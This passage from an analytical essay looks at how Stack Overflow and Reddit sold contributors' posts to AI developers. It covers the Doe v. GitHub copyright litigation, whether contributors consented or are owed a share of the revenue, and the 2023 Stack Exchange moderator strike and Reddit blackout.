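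The mining exception also may not cover everything that happens in training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that a model contained copies of the lyrics it had memorised and could repeat, and that the exception did not excuse those copies. A programmer could make the same argument if a model can reproduce a long function they wrote.

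### Doe v. GitHub

The lawsuit closest to the contributors' complaint was filed in 2022, when a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. The programmers had published code under open-source licences, which let others use it on certain conditions, very often that they keep the author's name and copyright notice. Copilot's models had trained on "all available public GitHub repositories", and the programmers gave examples in which Copilot reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without those notices.

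The plaintiffs relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to remove "copyright management information", such as the author's name or the terms of the licence, from a work. They also sued for breach of contract. They didn't base the case on an ordinary claim of copying. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (2024) explains that the plaintiffs' licences already allowed so much that some of the usual infringement claims weren't available.

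In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the claim about missing names. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Miller reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never had the name on it, rather than copying somebody's code and deleting the name. The court did accept that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to be allowed to sue.

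Groups representing internet users and technology companies welcomed the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had filed a brief in the case, and Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the outcome a win for programmers. A trade association for technology companies sided with the defendants for similar reasons, set out in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026). It feared that anyone who made something similar to an existing work could face a claim for leaving a name off. The worry is reasonable, since a programmer who writes a familiar function from memory doesn't add a copyright notice either. The result is still odd for the authors, because a law meant to protect their names doesn't help them when a machine prints their code almost unchanged and leaves the names out.

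CCIA also concedes that the ruling has limits, because a close enough resemblance can still be evidence that somebody removed a name. The court refused to consider the programmers' second theory, that the developers strip out names while preparing the training text, because the programmers had forfeited it at an earlier stage.

That theory might suit Stack Exchange better than GitHub. The API returns an answer with its author's name in a separate field, and a developer who trains only on the text has to leave that field out. But the law applies only if whoever removes the name has reason to know that doing so will enable or hide infringement, so fair use would again be a strong defence. A similar claim by an artist against Meta failed in August 2026, although the judge allowed the artist to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

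Two claims for breach of contract remain in the lower court. If an open-source licence is a contract, using the code without credit could breach it, and fair use is normally not a defence to breach of contract. Stack Exchange contributors couldn't simply rely on a win here, because CC BY-SA 4.0 expressly does not apply where an exception such as fair use applies. The case also concerns open-source licences in general, and apparently no court has yet decided whether a model trained on share-alike material must itself be share-alike.

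### CC signals

Creative Commons has considered changing its licences to deal with AI and decided against it for now. The licences cover only copyright and closely related rights, and they forbid extra restrictions. Under its trademark policy, anyone who adds a restriction that limits what the licence permits may no longer present the work as Creative Commons material. Stack Exchange's condition on its data dumps may conflict with these rules. Some Creative Commons users see any attempt to control AI beyond copyright as a betrayal of open sharing, while others think it essential.

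Instead the organisation is working on a separate scheme called CC signals. The Living Library's *Introducing CC Signals* reproduces the June 2025 announcement, which presents the scheme as a way to encourage AI developers to give something back. People would attach a short, software-readable statement to their work about how they would like AI developers to treat it. The first draft offered four choices. One asked only for credit. The other three asked for credit plus a contribution, in money or some other form, to the person who made the work, a similar contribution to the wider stock of shared knowledge, or a commitment to make the developer's model open.

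Nothing would have forced a developer to comply with the signals. Creative Commons hoped that following them would become a matter of good manners, as following robots.txt once was. By its own account, people who commented on the draft consistently told it that unenforced preferences do little to change who has power. In April 2026 Creative Commons accepted the criticism and announced that the project would go beyond signals, though it left the details for later. It had already begun pilot projects, described in *CC Signals* (2025), with partners who shared its aims. *Creative Commons Signals*, a tracker of such schemes, still lists the project as in progress, and its latest news of the project is a May 2026 plan to turn signals into "infrastructure".

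Applying the draft to Stack Exchange would have raised the question of who chooses the signals. Creative Commons intended them for both creators and "custodians of collections", and the custodian of the answers is a company that sells access to them. The company could pick one signal for the whole network, but it would then be speaking for millions of authors who disagree about AI. If each author chose instead, an answer by Marta and Leila might carry two signals.

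## Whether contributors consented, and whether they are owed a share

On 6 May, Stack Overflow (2024) told contributors about its agreement with OpenAI in a short post on its Meta site that left most of the details to a press release. The post called such partnerships "another revenue stream for us", like advertising or Stack Overflow for Teams, and said they would help pay for projects to benefit the community. By November 2025 the post had a net vote score of −1065.

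In the reply with the highest score (573), a user asked whether ChatGPT would credit Stack Overflow in general, the particular post or the person who wrote it. In the next (463), a user compared the company to Darth Vader altering a deal and added, "I feel violated, cheated upon, betrayed, and exploited." This user asked everyone who felt the same to upvote the reply, which probably raised its score. In a comment with 206 votes, a user asked whether the people who wrote the answers would get credit, access to the trained model or part of the profit.

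Some of the anger was about how the company announced the deal. In a popular reply, one person complained that the announcement was little more than two links, which contributors aren't supposed to post as an answer. A moderator said the moderators had no warning. A few people didn't mind the deal, including one who was happy for the company to make "even lots of money" from the answers as long as everyone could still read them.

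Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gain, community strain*, studied reactions to this announcement and three others, which covered the Google partnership, the use of ChatGPT's API and the company's 2025 developer survey. All four had negative scores, but the next lowest was only −459. The researchers, from Galway and Durham, followed the site from April 2023 to July 2025. Of 328 posts responding to the announcements, they analysed the 81 by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, a level about 9% of active users reach. They sorted these posts by theme and attitude, then checked the results with software that classifies a text's topic and tone.

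The reactions fell into five themes: attribution, compensation, autonomy (control over what happens to one's work), trust and representation. They were 98% negative on attribution, 99% on compensation and 84% on autonomy. A comment asking what contributors would get "for curating a multi-billion dollar corporation's data set" scored 314. One in favour of paying contributors scored 104, while one wishing for a veto over the Google partnership scored only 4.

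These percentages are weak evidence about contributors in general, because people who didn't mind the deals had less reason to reply. The researchers make no claim about the whole site. They interviewed nobody, so they couldn't ask contributors who complained about credit whether receiving it would have satisfied them. They describe contributors as "lacking legal ownership" of their work, although contributors own their posts.

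### The consent argument

Many people told the angry contributors that they had agreed to all this when they joined. The author of the Darth Vader reply answered that they had agreed only to "whatever type of processing a reasonable person could expect" at the time. In steps, the argument is:

1. By accepting a licence, contributors consent only to uses they could reasonably foresee.
2. They couldn't reasonably foresee that AI developers would train language models on their answers.
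3. So they didn't consent to training, and a company that sells their answers for this purpose goes beyond what they agreed to.

The second step is true of most answers but not all. The company was already welcoming machine learning contests in 2014, though a contest to predict which questions moderators will close is very different from a chatbot that replaces the site. People who have posted since ChatGPT appeared can hardly say that training was unforeseeable, but most of Stack Overflow's answers are older than that because activity has fallen so much.

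The first step is more doubtful, because people can consent to a broad range of uses without imagining each one. CC BY-SA allows reuse for any purpose, including commercial ones, and its main advantage is that strangers can use the content in new ways without tracking down thousands of authors. If consent covered only foreseeable uses, both OpenAI and volunteers who wanted to build something new from a data dump would have to guess what a programmer in 2011 might have imagined.

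The argument also applies to any AI training on the answers, whether or not they were sold. The licence expressly allows charging for answers, so contributors could foresee that somebody might do so. The unforeseeable part was the training, which AI developers were doing before they had any contract. If the argument is sound, Meta wronged contributors by training on the free dump as much as OpenAI did.

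A better version of the argument is that contributors consented to new uses, but not to uses that defeat the site's purpose. One commenter said that purpose was to build a library that would benefit other people first and the company second, and thought the deal didn't change that. Others expect chatbots to draw people away until nobody maintains the library. They may be right, but contributors never made their permission depend on the library being maintained. The founders even wanted outsiders to be able to take the answers and start a competing site.

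I think the contributors' best complaint is about credit. CC BY-SA allows use for any purpose on certain conditions, including credit, so an author can accept every use and still object when somebody ignores the conditions. The usual reply, that contributors chose an open licence, doesn't answer this complaint if the company gives OpenAI the answers under its own looser licence, because the company would then be relying on half a sentence in terms of service that few people read. One commenter called it "incredibly deceiving" to promise CC BY-SA and undo it later in the same terms. Such a clause may well be binding, but it is poor evidence that anyone knowingly gave up the right to credit.

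It is unclear whether the company did this. A former employee said in the thread that the company believes it holds a second licence. But another contributor recalled asking about the earlier Google partnership and being told that the company was supplying the posts only under Creative Commons terms.

Reddit's users did not choose an open licence, and Reddit never promised them credit. Whether they consented depends entirely on the user agreement.

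### The fair-share argument

Someone who accepts that contributors consented may still think that the company should pay them:

1. Contributors wrote the answers, and improved and rated them, so they made most of what AI developers are buying.
2. People who make most of a product deserve a share of the money when somebody sells it.
3. The company sells access to the answers and pays the contributors nothing.
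4. So it owes them a share.

Stack Overflow has come close to accepting that contributors are owed a share. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, wanted AI developers to pay sites for their text, but also wrote in an April 2023 company post, quoted by Scholtz and colleagues, "We want to craft models that reward the users who contribute." If a company deserves payment for text that AI developers could already copy for free, the people who wrote the text seem to deserve payment too.

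The company has good reason to keep part of the money, perhaps most of it. It pays for the servers and staff, and did so for years when the archive earned little. It also supplies much of what the contracts add, such as the API and quick access to new posts. But this doesn't justify keeping everything, because nobody would pay for quick access to the site without the contributors' posts.

Another reply is that contributors have already been rewarded with help, reputation and sometimes a job. Most of that help came from other contributors, who also cast the votes behind each person's reputation. Contributors may owe one another nothing, but this doesn't settle what the company owes them. Chatbots also interrupt the exchange of help for votes, because a programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT doesn't vote for any contributor whose answer it drew on. One commenter offered to accept the deal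 if AI systems upvoted the answers they used.

The moderator rene answered more directly in *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI*, saying that the company gets money and contributors get "more and better features" on the site. In its press release, Stack Overflow similarly promised better products for the community's "health, growth, and engagement". This could be fair, but contributors can't judge it without knowing how much the company receives and how much it spends on them.

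The second step of the argument is also questionable. People who give something away don't usually expect a share of what others later earn from it. The contributor who didn't mind the company making a lot of money said that anyone who wanted credit or payment could publish on their own website. The company's income is irrelevant to someone who contributed on those terms. Others contributed because they thought of the site as a joint project, and they have more reason to feel that one partner has sold it.

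### What a share would amount to

The usual practical objection to sharing the revenue is that each person would get almost nothing. Reddit's "other" revenue, which includes its data licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo gives its daily audience as 130.3 million people. If Reddit divided it all equally among them, each would get about 37 cents for the quarter.

The result was much the same when the deals were new. Knowledge at Wharton, citing Reuters, reported that the OpenAI contract might bring in $50 million to $60 million a year, when Reddit had 80 million daily users. That comes to 63 to 75 cents per daily user per year.

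But this calculation divides the money among the wrong people. Most of Reddit's daily visitors only read, and nearly 59% of them weren't logged in that quarter. Many people who wrote the archive don't visit on a given day, and some left years ago. Paying only the people who wrote well-rated posts would give a very different answer, but Reddit doesn't publish how many there are. The last row below uses the 75,000 loyal users Reddit had in mind for its 2024 share offer, according to *Reddit's 'unusual' move to reward loyal users in its IPO* (Adamczyk, 2024).

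| Who gets the money | Number of people | Each, per quarter | Each, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every daily visitor | 130.3 million | $0.37 | $1.47 |
| Daily visitors who log in | about 53 million | $0.90 | $3.60 |
| One in a hundred daily visitors | 1.3 million | $37 | $147 |
| The most loyal users | 75,000 | $640 | $2,560 |

All these figures are too high, because some of the "other" revenue may have nothing to do with AI and Reddit would have to keep some of the money to cover its costs. Even so, a few hundred dollars a quarter would matter to many people. Stack Overflow hasn't published its prices, but for every million dollars of income divided equally among its 36 million answers, someone with a thousand answers would get about $28.

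The company could owe a large sum even if each contributor's share is small. If it owes a million people $37 each, it owes $37 million. But small shares make individual payments a clumsy way to settle the debt. Paying by upvote would reward old answers and good jokes, and would attract people who post AI-written answers in bulk. Editors would also want part of the money for improving other people's posts. It would be simpler to put the money into a common fund for the site and let contributors decide how to spend it.

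### What Reddit has offered its users

When Reddit went public in March 2024, it let some users buy shares at the same price as professional investors. In its filing, Reddit said it wanted "our users to be our owners" (quoted in Storyboard18, *Reddit IPO*). It planned to rank eligible people in tiers according to their contributions, measured partly by karma, Reddit's reputation score (OPB, *Meet RDDT*, 2024).

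The offer covered about 8% of the shares in the flotation. Fortune (2024) reports that users and moderators qualified if they had opened their accounts before 1 January, but that the same 8% was also reserved for some board members and for friends and family of some employees and directors. According to KQED, these buyers could sell immediately, while company officers and employees had to wait, possibly up to six months.

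Reddit (2024) priced the 22 million shares at $34 each, so the reserved shares were worth about $60 million, which is also the reported annual price of Google's contract. But users had to buy these shares. If 75,000 users had bought all the reserved shares, each would have received about 23 and paid about $800. The offer gave users a chance to profit only if they had money to risk.

Reddit's finance chief told Axios that tens of thousands of users had bought shares in the company's IPO and that the price had risen on the first day (*Reddit CFO says "tens of thousands" of users bought IPO shares*, 2024). The company couldn't say how many shares had gone to users. Contributors who bought shares and kept them now benefit a little from the data contracts, like any other shareholder.

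Reddit had also started a programme in 2023 that pays some users in cash. Readers can buy a virtual token called gold and award it to posts they like. At launch, according to Engadget's *Reddit turns top contributors' Reddit Gold into real-world money*, a user who had received at least 10 gold and 100 karma in the past year could exchange each gold for 90 cents. Users with more than 5,000 karma got a dollar for each. Only adults in the United States could join at first.

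Reddit's payments to contributors show that a large site can pay people according to how readers rate their posts. But the money comes from readers who buy gold, and an author whose old answers were useful for training a model gets nothing unless a reader rewards them. Reddit has not announced a plan to share its licensing income with the people who wrote the posts.

### The Huffington Post bloggers

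An American court rejected a fair-share claim in 2012. The Huffington Post was a news and opinion site that published thousands of unpaid bloggers, and AOL bought it in 2011 for about $315 million. One of the bloggers, Jonathan Tasini, had made 216 submissions over more than five years. Tasini sued on behalf of an estimated 9,000 others as well, according to Reuters' *Unpaid bloggers' lawsuit versus Huffington Post tossed*. They wanted $105 million, a third of the price, or roughly $11,700 each. (This is far more than any Reddit user could expect, because they were claiming part of the value of a whole company and there were relatively few of them.)

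*Tasini v. Huffington Opposition to MTD* (2012), the bloggers' response to the site's request to dismiss the case, argued that writers needed such payments for writing to remain a viable vocation online. The bloggers' main claim was unjust enrichment, so under New York law they had to show that the site had benefited at their expense and that "equity and good conscience" required it to pay them back.

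Judge John Koeltl dismissed the Huffington Post bloggers' lawsuit in March 2012. *Lawsuit From Huffington Post Unpaid Contributors Gets the Boot* (Balasubramani, 2012) quotes the central passage, where the judge said the bloggers had never expected payment and had accepted the bargain with "eyes wide open". The site had offered exposure and provided it. The judge thought the bloggers were trying to "change the rules of the game after the game has been played".

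The bloggers appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Tasini v. AOL, Inc.* (2012). They said they had believed their work was a public service that the site would not sell to "Big Media". The court replied that their complaint didn't allege that the site had ever told them this. The bloggers also knew that the site was a business that earned advertising money from their posts. The court upheld the dismissal that December.

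Most of this reasoning applies to Stack Overflow and Reddit, whose contributors also worked for free on sites they knew to be businesses. But Stack Overflow's contributors, unlike the bloggers, had a promise from the company that anyone who reused their work would have to credit them. Credit was part of their reward, as exposure was for the bloggers. If the company has helped OpenAI use the answers without credit, it can't so easily argue that it kept its side of the bargain.

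Contributors would still have a difficult case. The terms of service expressly let the company exploit posts commercially, and courts are reluctant to add a payment that a contract leaves out. A court might also decide that the claim was really a copyright claim, as the judge in the SerpApi case did with Reddit's claim of unjust enrichment. Contributors who want money would probably do better to bargain than to sue.

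### Whether the grievance is profit, AI or the lack of a say

The OpenAI deal combined several things that contributors might dislike, so it is hard to tell which angered them most. It helps to imagine changing them one at a time and ask whether a contributor would still object.

Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service run by the non-profit foundation behind Wikipedia, sells companies such as Google faster and more convenient access to articles that everyone else can read and download for free. The volunteers who write the articles receive none of the money. People who accept this arrangement but object to Stack Overflow's deal don't oppose every sale of volunteers' work to AI developers. They may object to Stack Overflow's owners being able to keep the profit. One contributor who left after the announcement asked why anyone should work for the company instead of a non-profit, and moved to Codidact.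 The two cases also differ because Wikipedia doesn't make people who download its articles promise not to train models on them, and its editors ask for less credit.

Someone who objects only to Stack Overflow's profit should prefer that the company give AI developers the archive for nothing. Someone who objects to AI developers getting rich from volunteers' work should like that even less than the sale, since the developers would keep all the profit. Before 2023, the arrangement was close to a gift, because anyone could download the dump without logging in. Contributors complained much less then, though many probably didn't know that AI developers were using their answers. One reply, with a score of 47, said the company should have sued OpenAI and would have been a hero even if it had failed. Another contributor wrote that training ChatGPT on an answer simply "enlarge[s] the group of people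 who might be helped", and presumably wouldn't mind either arrangement.

In the last case, the company sells the content on the same terms as in the OpenAI deal, but only after most contributors approve the sale in a vote. Several people in the thread complained that the company hadn't consulted them, and a vote might have satisfied some of them. One, who had returned after four years away, was "not anti-AI" but objected that the company hadn't discussed the partnership with its users. A vote would change little for others, because an author who opposes training hasn't consented just because 60% of the other voters are in favour. Many of the people who wrote the early answers have also left and wouldn't vote.

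A vote and an individual choice therefore address different complaints. Scholtz and colleagues recommend both, and point to Wikipedia's public consultations on policy and to Mozilla's Common Voice, which lets people who donate voice recordings opt out later. Stack Overflow could leave a contributor's answer out of the product it sells, although it couldn't stop others from using the answer under CC BY-SA. One of the first questions in the thread was whether the company would leave answers out on request.

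Companies normally keep a contract secret until they sign it, as one commenter conceded, so a vote on the final text may be impractical. Stack Overflow could instead have asked contributors in advance what conditions any buyer should meet. It didn't, nor did it tell even the moderators about the deal beforehand. One commenter thought this secrecy broke an agreement the moderators had reached with the company less than a year earlier. Another replied that the agreement covered only major changes to products and policies, so it didn't apply to a partnership.

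## Strikes and blackouts

A single contributor has little influence over a company that hosts millions of posts, but several hundred moderators may have a good deal if they jointly withhold work the company relies on until it changes something. Moderators on Stack Exchange and Reddit organised such protests in June 2023, a week apart. The Stack Exchange moderators won a written agreement, but the Reddit moderators won very little.

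### Voice, exit and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things people can do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay and complain when they could leave. A contributor who writes an angry post on Meta is using voice, and one who moves to Codidact is using exit.

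A company has more reason to listen to complaints from people who could go elsewhere. But departures can also weaken the complaints, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman placed strikes on the border between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining), since strikers withdraw but mean to come back.

In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) use these ideas to explain the Stack Exchange strike. They analysed 2,070 answers and comments posted on Meta between June 2023 and September 2024, and interviewed 14 people. Eight were current or former moderators or former employees, and six were ordinary users.

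### Why Stack Exchange's moderators stopped work

Interviewees said the trouble began long before ChatGPT. In 2019 the company dismissed a well-known volunteer moderator called Monica, without warning and for unclear reasons. Several other moderators resigned in protest. Contributors were still bringing up the case in 2023, and one interviewee said it and later disputes had produced "a cascade of frustration".

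Contributors also objected to the company's proposal to let people vote without first earning any reputation, and suspected that some of the researchers who recommended it had never used the site. A former community manager, who had mediated between the company and its contributors, complained that the company had neglected the volunteers' tools as the network grew. It had also stopped discussing its business plans in public and consulted only people who had signed confidentiality agreements. The manager stopped talking because it was no longer clear which subjects were allowed.

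Newcomers then found that they could gain reputation quickly by posting answers written by ChatGPT, often without checking them. Moderators deleted these answers and suspended the users who posted them. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop. The next day it published a policy that differed from the private one. Moderators must keep private rules confidential, so they couldn't properly explain the difference to other users.

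The company thought moderators were relying on unreliable AI detectors and driving away newcomers. This worry was reasonable, because detectors do make mistakes and it is harsh to suspend a newcomer who wrote their own answer. But moderators said they mainly looked for signs of AI writing themselves, and the strikers' open letter described the new policy as a near-total ban on moderating AI-generated posts. The company could have told moderators not to trust detectors without restricting them nearly so much.

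### How the strike worked

Moderators began planning on 1 June in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and published their letter on 5 June. They set up a public Discord server and a website for the letter, and posted regular updates on Meta. This let a small group make decisions quickly while thousands of others followed the updates. But people outside the group often didn't know the history. One user learned about Monica only by following links from the strike posts, and then decided to support the strike.

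The strikers stopped dealing with reported posts, and many ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. Volunteers also suspended SmokeDetector, a program they had built to find spam. Mithical, one of the strike's leaders, told IT Brew (2023) that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more before staff removed it or enough users reported it.

The strike's effect depended on the size of the site. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could cope for five days without moderators, but that Stack Overflow's queues "would fill up immediately". On the mathematics site, where nearly all the moderators had joined the strike, one user wrote in July that they had seen no sign of it outside the discussion pages.

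The strikers wanted to be able to remove AI-written posts again. They also wanted the company to consult contributors before major changes to its policies or software, and to accept some remedy if it broke its agreement with moderators. A few days into the strike, they also demanded the return of the data dump, which the company granted within a week.

### The settlement of August 2023

The remaining demands took until August. Each side had three negotiators, and the strikers elected theirs. The negotiators met on a Discord server that both sides administered, and reached an agreement on 2 August. Its main terms were:

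- *AI-written posts.* Moderators may act on them by using a set of signs agreed with the company. The signs are secret, which was the moderators' own choice, presumably because people would otherwise learn to avoid them.
- *New policies.* Moderators get at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network. The company must then publish the policy on Meta.
- *Data.* The company committed itself to the dumps, the API and the Data Explorer. DevClass reports that the commitment came with a condition about charging those who build models, which some contributors thought incompatible with CC BY-SA.
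- *Broken promises.* There is a process for cases where the company appears to have violated its agreement with moderators.

Moderators voted 50 to 0 on Discord to end the strike, and other users voted 130 to 7. The organisers called it off on 7 August and left individuals to decide whether to return.

Some contributors remained suspicious. In comments preserved in *Timeline for Moderation strike* (2023), one wanted the chief executive to state his agreement personally, and another wrote that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". But the strike changed how moderators work. *Reshaping platform governmentality*, a second academic study, finds that the secret signs and revised procedures also led to changes in the site's technology.

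### How far to trust the strikers' account

Wu and colleagues conclude that AI triggered the strike but that years of distrust made it possible. A former moderator told them that the same problem in 2015 would not have caused one. Their conclusion is plausible, and the messages on Meta support it, since many were written during the dispute. But the moderator's claim can't be tested, and people who have fallen out with a company tend to see its earlier behaviour in a worse light. The interviews also took place at least a year after the strike ended.

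The interviewees were probably more committed than most contributors. The researchers approached 195 people and recruited partly through a Discord server that moderators had created during the strike. Thirteen of the 14 interviewees had been active on the network for at least five years. The researchers also left out discussions with few votes, which might have contained less popular opinions.

The larger gap is that none of the interviewees still worked at the company, so the study is good evidence of why people struck but not of why the managers wrote the AI policy or why they settled. They may have feared losing their moderators or decided that the policy was a mistake. The researchers also didn't count the strikers or measure how the quality of posts changed.

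### The Reddit blackout

Reddit justified its API charges by pointing to AI developers. When the company announced them in April 2023, Huffman said it didn't need to give its value "to some of the largest companies in the world for free", as quoted by Fortune (2023). But the charges did the most immediate damage to independent developers of phone apps. Reddit had no official app under its own name until 2016, and many people still preferred apps built by others.

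Reddit charged 24 cents per thousand requests above a free allowance. The developer of Apollo, an app with about 900,000 daily users, calculated that this would cost $20 million a year, or about $22 per user. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) puts Reddit's advertising revenue at only about $12 a year per average daily user. Apollo's users may well have been more active than average, but the price still looks high as compensation for serving them.

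AI developers can't be the whole explanation for the fees Reddit charged apps, because Reddit could set different terms for different customers. It exempted some apps for disabled people and promised that moderators' tools and bots would keep free access, according to Fortune (2023). It could have offered Apollo a lower price while still charging OpenAI. The independent apps didn't show Reddit's advertisements, so the company had its own reasons for wanting their users to switch to its official app.

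Reddit moderators protested by making their forums private, which stopped the public from reading them. *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (Morris, 2023) reported that nearly 7,200 forums were closed on the morning of 12 June. The sudden change briefly crashed the site. People spent 7% to 16% less time on Reddit during the blackout, according to *Reddit Captures 7% to 16% Less Audience Time During Blackout* (Similarweb, 2023).

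The blackout also affected people who had never heard of Apollo. New Statesman (2023) reported that search results got worse within days because Reddit answers, some more than ten years old, had become unavailable. Moderators had written few of those answers. Like the company, they were using their control over access to other people's posts, and they couldn't have consulted most of those people.

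Organisers had planned a two-day protest, but many forums stayed closed longer. Reddit refused to change its prices and warned moderators that it could replace them if they didn't reopen. Some reopened but protested in other ways. The moderators of r/Art, one of the largest forums, allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver, and others marked their forums as adult content to disrupt advertising. As the protest approached its third week, 2,503 forums were still closed, according to Slashdot's *Thousands of Subreddits Remain Dark as Reddit Protests Approach Third Week*. Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of June. In July Reddit took over a men's fashion forum whose moderators had wanted its members to move elsewhere.

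### How many people left Reddit

Waltenberger and colleagues studied what happened to people who had relied on the independent apps. Reddit's data doesn't show which app someone uses, so the researchers included everyone who had posted in forums about six of the apps during 2023, a sample of 9,125 people and more than five million comments. They compared February to May, before the protests, with August to November.

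| Measured per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users who commented or posted | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| Comments by app users | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Active app users who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| Active users in ten large forums | 127,200 | 126,725 | no significant change |

The first figure is the drop in the number of app users active on an average day. The researchers describe it as 22% of app users leaving permanently, but it could also reflect people staying and posting less often. Some of the fall may be ordinary turnover. In the six months before the shutdown, about six people in the sample made their last comment on a typical day, or roughly 1,100 in total. But 331 made their last comment on 30 June alone, so the shutdown clearly drove people away.

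About half of those who had threatened to leave evidently didn't. The study therefore gives a company some reason to discount such threats, though people who made them were still much more likely to leave than other app users.

Activity on Reddit as a whole barely changed. The ten large forums were the ones app users liked best, so a serious loss should have been visible there. However, most of them were about sport and news. A small forum where three experts answer most of the questions could suffer badly without affecting these totals. The study also can't show whether the remaining posts got worse, or how many moderators left.

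The researchers estimate that the shutdown earned Reddit an extra $16 million to $18 million a year, because the people who stayed now saw its advertisements. This figure is rough because it relies on Apollo's own count of its users and assumes that people who switched brought in as much revenue as other users.

### Why Stack Exchange's moderators won more

The number of protesters doesn't explain the difference. In 2015 moderators closed 2,278 Reddit forums over an earlier dispute and persuaded the company to negotiate, according to MIT Media Lab's *Going Dark*. Eight years later, three times as many forums closed, but Reddit conceded much less. Schmitz and Samory (2025), in *From Volunteerism to Corporatization*, see the two blackouts as signs of tension that grew as Reddit's owners tightened control over a once loosely organised site.

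The protesters' demands probably mattered more. Stack Exchange's moderators wanted to keep removing bad answers for free, which cost the company little and protected the quality of the answers it hoped to sell. Reddit's moderators wanted the company to give up income while it was preparing to go public, so an equally strong protest would have been less likely to succeed there.

The two groups also withheld different things. Reddit moderators closed their forums, which caused immediate disruption, but Reddit could reopen them with new moderators. Stack Exchange volunteers withheld their work. The company had just laid off employees, and its remaining staff had to do that work themselves or leave it undone.

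The wages needed to replace Reddit's moderators may be small relative to its revenue, but new moderators also need to know the subject. According to Context, researchers at Northwestern University valued the moderators' work at about $3.4 million a year in wages, less than half a percent of Reddit's 2023 revenue. A new moderator on a medieval history forum, for example, can't learn in a weekend to recognize which confident answers are wrong.

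Some of the gains have lasted better than others:

| What volunteers had after the protests | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange moderators could act on AI-written posts | The agreed signs were still in use in May 2024 |
| They could comment on binding policies in advance | The company gave them no warning of the OpenAI deal, and contributors disagree about whether the rule covered it |
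| The data dump was back | The company added conditions in July 2024 |
| Reddit moderators' bots had free API access | Reddit plans to end public API access in March 2027 |
| Reddit moderators could close their forums | They have needed staff approval since autumn 2024 |

The last change makes another blackout very difficult. Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible* explains that moderators must now ask Reddit's staff before making a public forum private. Knobloch's *Reaction to protests* adds that they need permission to relabel a forum as adult content, another tactic from 2023. Moderators can still stop working, as those on Stack Exchange did, but they can no longer easily prevent other users from contributing.

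### Binding promises

Wu and colleagues recommend that companies bind themselves to give contributors a real say, so that people don't need to strike. They suggest a contributors' representative on the company's board with a veto over network-wide moderation policies. They also want a review board of users, moderators and staff to oversee what the company shares with AI developers.

Reddit's behaviour since then is a good argument for binding promises, because its non-binding ones have been easy to change. In August 2026 an employee wrote that Reddit would "continue to support limited public API access" and that third-party apps would have to move to its own developer platform. On 30 September the company announced that it would accept no new requests for public access after 31 October and would end existing public access in March 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in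 March 2027*). The bots Reddit had promised to protect in 2023 will have to move to the company's platform or get a separate agreement. Reddit is offering developers money towards the move, but volunteers will have to rewrite tools that already work.

The Stack Exchange settlement was closer to what the researchers want, and they treat it as a success. Moderators saw a draft of the 2024 conditions on the data dump, but they couldn't block them because they had only a right to comment. The OpenAI deal exposed another weakness, since Stack Exchange could treat a contract with an outside business as separate from its policies.

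The proposed review board would address that second problem directly, and a veto would be much stronger than a seven-day comment period. But the company's owner has little obvious reason to give volunteers a veto. It would also be hard to choose someone to represent everyone who wrote the answers, because many of them have left and active moderators would probably dominate an election. A narrower promise might be easier to get, such as a commitment to publish the conditions the company will require for crediting contributors before it signs any data licensing deal.

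### A credible alternative

The researchers' other proposal is to make contributors' threat to leave credible. If contributors have a working site to move to, the company should be more willing to listen before they go. The researchers suggest that contributors keep backups and meet regularly somewhere the company doesn't control, starting before any dispute begins.

By this standard, Stack Exchange's contributors were unusually well prepared in 2023. They had an open licence, years of data dumps and an alternative site, Codidact, which dated from the aftermath of the 2019 dispute. None of this stopped the company from imposing its AI policy. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues why another site wasn't enough: "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." A contributor with a hard question needs the few people who can answer it, and they may have moved to different sites or stayed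 on the old one.

Reddit's users had no open licence and no official archive to take with them. Lemmy, a network of independent forums, grew from about 1,400 active users to 69,000 in the month of the shutdown, a negligible number for Reddit, and soon lost more than half of them.

An alternative may still have some effect before anyone moves, because a company can't be sure how many people will follow the first to leave. But the threat of leaving is weak if the company expects to need fewer volunteers. In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, a tool that uses language models to judge whether a post breaks a forum's rules. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 forums and will make it available to every new forum, according to The Next Web (2026). Moderators still write the rules, and many will be glad of the help. If the tool works well, though, a future strike would leave much less work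 undone.

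## Do people stop contributing?

Most people who stop contributing to a question-and-answer site leave without protest or explanation, so it is hard to know why they left. Some resent the sale of their answers, while others now ask a chatbot and no longer think about the site. Stack Overflow had also been losing people for years before ChatGPT appeared.

The reasons people stop contributing matter to anyone who hopes to bargain with the company. If the deals drive contributors away, the company is damaging what it sells and could protect itself by treating contributors better. But better treatment won't bring many people back if they leave because a chatbot answers in seconds.

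### How far contributions have fallen

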